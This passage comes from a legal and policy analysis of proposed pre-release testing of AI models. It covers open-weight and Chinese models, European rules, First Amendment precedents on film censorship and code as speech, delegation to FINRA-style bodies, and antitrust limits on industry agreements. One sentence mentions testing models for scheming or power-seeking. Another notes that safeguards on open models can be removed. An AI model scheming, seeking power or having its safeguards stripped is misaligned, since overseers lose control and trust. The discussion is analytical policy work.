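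Amodei distinguishes mandatory testing from a ban, but a test that blocked an open model because its safeguards can be removed would amount to a ban on that model. He would answer that the ban would rest on evidence about that one model and leave weaker open models alone, which is a real difference. He also mentions research on training models in separable modules, which might eventually make open models safer.

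He concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. MacCarthy makes a similar argument about cyberattacks and loss of control. Until there is an agreement, chip controls may affect Chinese models more than an American test would, since they can slow training that no American examiner sees. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at one loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

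Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheap Chinese models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed the letter. The report and Amodei's denial could both be true, because a company can seek restrictions short of a ban.

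### What happened to the proposed ban

Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the industry protested, they dropped these ideas for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. On 4 August, White House officials told companies that the new testing framework would not apply to open-weight models, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

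By November the administration was considering a much milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials had still not punished or restricted any Chinese AI company over the issue. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

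Some members of Congress want to go further. The Republican chairmen behind the House report called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A separate bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. These rules would reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and might keep a hidden flaw out of a power station. They could not replace a release test, because they restrict models by origin and would not cover an equally dangerous American one.

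### A European release

If a European open-weight model such as Mistral Large 4 had systemic risk, the AI Act would require its French developer, Mistral, to test it and report serious incidents. The Commission could fine Mistral up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. Moonshot has the same duties if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but a fine would be harder to collect from a company in Beijing than from Mistral, whose headquarters and staff are within reach of European regulators.

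Mistral would also have more reason than a Chinese company to cooperate with an American examiner. It wants American business customers, and giving the U.S. government a model is less risky for it because France and the United States are allies. If the examiner did not pass the model, Mistral could still publish the weights in Europe. Americans could then download them from a European site, and the U.S. government would have to decide whether to block a product that an ally's regulators allowed.

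Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals would avoid some of these conflicts. But under European law, developers evaluate their own models and regulators issue no approval before release, so an American examiner would have no approval to accept. Either Europe would first have to add an independent test, or the United States would have to accept Mistral's evaluation of its own models even though it would not accept Google's.

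## Constitutional and antitrust limits

If an examiner stopped an American developer from releasing a model, the developer would probably sue. It could argue that the government was restricting its speech, or that Congress had given public power to a private body. Developers that agreed on tests among themselves, without a law, could instead be sued for conspiring to restrict competition.

### Film censors and the First Amendment

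The First Amendment stops American governments from abridging the freedom of speech, but the courts didn't always apply it to films. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that showing films was simply a business, and let Ohio's censors decide which ones the public could see. The Court reversed that position in *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), after New York withdrew the licence for Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle* because officials considered it sacrilegious. It held that films communicate ideas and that making them for profit doesn't remove their protection. An AI developer would therefore not lose a free-speech case just because it charges for its model.

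States could still require a licence to show a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's censors. A court convicted him even though the state conceded that the censors would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a censor had to prove that the First Amendment did not protect a film. The censor also had to license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court had to rule promptly. Maryland rewrote its law and kept its censors until 1981.

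These rules could limit how long a model review lasts. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance under which 50 to 57 days could pass before a case reached a judge. Hassabis's 30 days would be shorter than that, but the 60 days possible under the American AI Security Act would be longer. A court might allow more time for a model, which is much harder to examine than a two-hour film.

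The rules could also determine who loses when test results are unclear. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe, whereas a film censor had to justify banning a film. If a court treated models like films, it would probably reject a law that blocked every model whose developer could not prove it safe. The original FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend, because the commerce secretary would have to justify a suspension at a hearing.

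The government would reply that it regulates what a model does, not what it expresses. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because officials did not consider what people planned to say there. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that tests for conduct such as scheming or power-seeking could be treated similarly. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend this way, because the examiner has to judge what the text says.

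A court would then probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher believe a narrow law could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes.

A developer could answer that a mandatory test would change lawful speech too, since Mark and Scher accept that safety training can worsen a model's political bias. They are confident that an approval law would survive in court, but Scher has a stake in that conclusion as an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Their conditions for such a law are still close to those in *Freedman*. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions,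 access to a court and a burden of proof on the government.

The government's practice in 2026 would not meet those conditions, since its threshold is classified and its order against Fable 5 gave no detailed reasons. Calling a review voluntary is not a complete defence either. In 1963 the Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that "advised" distributors which books were objectionable, because its notices hinted at prosecution. In 2024 the Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about GPT-5.6, but it would have had to show that officials threatened it rather than just asked.

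### Whether weights are speech

All these arguments assume that releasing a model is speech. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one, partly because the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The *Bernstein* opinion is therefore not binding, though judges may still find it persuasive.

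*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges must also consider what the program can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting code for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but allowed the order because it targeted the code's function.

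Mark and Scher argue that weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because nobody can read trillions of numbers, and engineers do not discuss them one by one. Weights instruct a machine, as object code (the compiled form of a program) does, and the *Bernstein* ruling did not extend to object code. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and debate.

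A developer could reply that players can't read a video game's compiled code either. Yet in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children, because games communicate ideas. The government would respond that a model's developer doesn't choose each answer the way a game's writers choose its words and pictures. But the Court has also recognized the rights of people who receive speech. In 1965 it protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 could cite that decision even if Moonshot had no free-speech rights in the United States.

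Two rulings from 2025 somewhat help the government. In January the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on American users. In May a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Neither case involved publishing weights. If judges follow *Junger* and *Corley*, they may well treat weights as partly expressive but let the government restrict a model because of a specific dangerous function.

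An open-weight developer has a stronger speech argument than a closed one, because it publishes its weights rather than only running a service. A court might apply the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Damage from published weights could easily be irreparable, but a test score would seldom prove that it was immediate.

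In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An American developer could argue that blocking its weights was equally pointless if a comparable Chinese model was already online.

### Private bodies with government power

The Constitution mainly restricts governments, so a private board can give a film or a model a harsh grade without violating it. Constitutional limits come into play when a law makes a private body's decisions binding. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours for everyone else in the industry. It upheld a later coal law in 1940 because producers could only propose prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

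Lawyers call this rule the private nondelegation doctrine. The most important court decision for a FINRA-style AI body is the D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024). Alpine, a brokerage, had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. FINRA considered some of Alpine's fees unreasonable and ordered the firm to stop charging them. FINRA later alleged that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times, and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. An expulsion would have taken effect immediately. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend it, but a full decision can take weeks or months, and Alpine said it would have had to close.

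The court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. It let the proceeding continue and did not block lesser penalties, since FINRA can return a fine or lift an order. The ruling was preliminary and covered one kind of expulsion. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024), Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA was using power that belongs to the president and his officers.

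FINRA has mostly won since then. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The Trump administration had opposed the appeal, arguing only that the case was at too early a stage (Quinn Emanuel, *FINRA Under Fire*). On the day of the Court's decision, FINRA proposed giving firms more time to seek SEC review of certain sanctions (Cahill, *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge*, 2025). In April 2026 a district judge dismissed Alpine's lawsuit, ruling for FINRA on seven of eight claims and finding that she had no jurisdiction over the last (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

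An AI standards body that blocked a start-up's only model could cause the kind of harm that worried the court in *Alpine*, because the company might go out of business before it could win an appeal. Letting the start-up release its model during the appeal would keep the company in business but could defeat the purpose of the test, especially if the weights were open. Congress could reduce this problem by having the standards body recommend a block and requiring the supervising agency to decide within a few days.

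The supervisor would need other powers too. Thomas says it must approve the body's rules before they take effect, and that some courts also want it to be able to change them. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against a private authority that Congress had created to regulate horse racing, because the FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress gave the FTC that power about six weeks later. Thomas would also let the supervisor of an AI body enforce the rules itself, because giving the private body sole control of enforcement would raise the same constitutional problem.

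Stronger supervision might not satisfy WLF, which argues that the government must properly appoint anyone who exercises executive power. WLF has asked the D.C. Circuit to void penalties that FINRA imposed, because no constitutional officer appointed FINRA's hearing officers (WLF, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, 2026). Thomas wants the AI body to have a board that the president cannot remove, now that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But making the board more independent would strengthen WLF's objection. Congress could have the supervisor appoint the board, much as the SEC appoints the board that oversees company auditors, but this would give politicians more influence over it.

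### Agreements between competitors

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government power, so the delegation argument would not apply to it. Its main legal risk is antitrust, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, courts condemn deals that do nothing but fix prices or limit output, without considering any benefits. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

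A court would probably judge a shared safety test under the rule of reason, but companies can still break the law by misusing a standards body. In 1980 makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1988. Developers of closed models might face a similar claim if they designed a test to exclude open models for reasons unrelated to safety. Cloud companies might also face one if they agreed to refuse unrated models, although each could usually refuse on its own.

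An agreement to delay releases is riskier under antitrust law because it limits what customers can buy, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would make buildings less safe.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

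In the September post that Townhall reproduces, Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He is right that neither company needs a waiver to delay its own model. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the other, and antitrust law may forbid the two from promising each other to wait. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". Taken literally, that would be an agreement between competitors to limit output.

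The government has been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to cooperation on safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was considering new guidance, and Woodward alluded to a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats.

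That precedent would cover a warning about a new jailbreak much better than an agreement on release dates. New guidance also would not bind state attorneys general or private companies, so they could still sue developers. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times its losses.

A statute would give firmer protection, but government supervision can help even without an explicit antitrust exemption. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas broker sue the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off his telephone links to its members without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a lawsuit over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did supervise those. The supervision that an AI body would need after *Alpine* could therefore also protect its members from antitrust claims. Thomas would still write an antitrust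 exception into the statute. He suggests that, in the meantime, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would shield them from antitrust liability.

### Which regimes are most exposed

The table ranks the regimes from least to most exposed to a legal challenge, assuming that Congress has authorised the last three by statute.

| Regime | Free speech | Delegation | Antitrust |
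|---|---|---|---|
| Private ratings | Little risk unless officials coerce developers | None | The main risk, especially if competitors agree to delay or exclude products |
| Agency approval of closed models | A serious challenge, which clear standards and quick court review would weaken | Little risk if government staff decide | Little risk, because the law requires the delay |
| Supervised self-regulation with power to block models | Much the same as for an agency | The main added risk | Little risk if the supervisor has real control |
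| Approval applied to published weights | The greatest risk | Depends on who decides | Little risk if the law requires the delay |

Private ratings carry the least legal risk because their designers can avoid most antitrust problems by publishing the criteria, letting rivals take part and leaving each company to choose its own release date. Supervised self-regulation is riskier than agency approval only if the private body can also block a model, because it would then face both speech and delegation challenges. A private body that mostly inspected companies, as FINRA does, would carry less legal risk than an approval agency. Mark and Scher warn that an agency could not safely set up an approval regime under its existing powers, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise such an important step.

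Requiring approval before weights are published is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge because it restricts publication itself, and the government would often have to rely on predictions about what strangers might do with altered copies. If a judge suspended the law while hearing the case, the developer could publish the weights that day, and the government could not recall them even if it later won.
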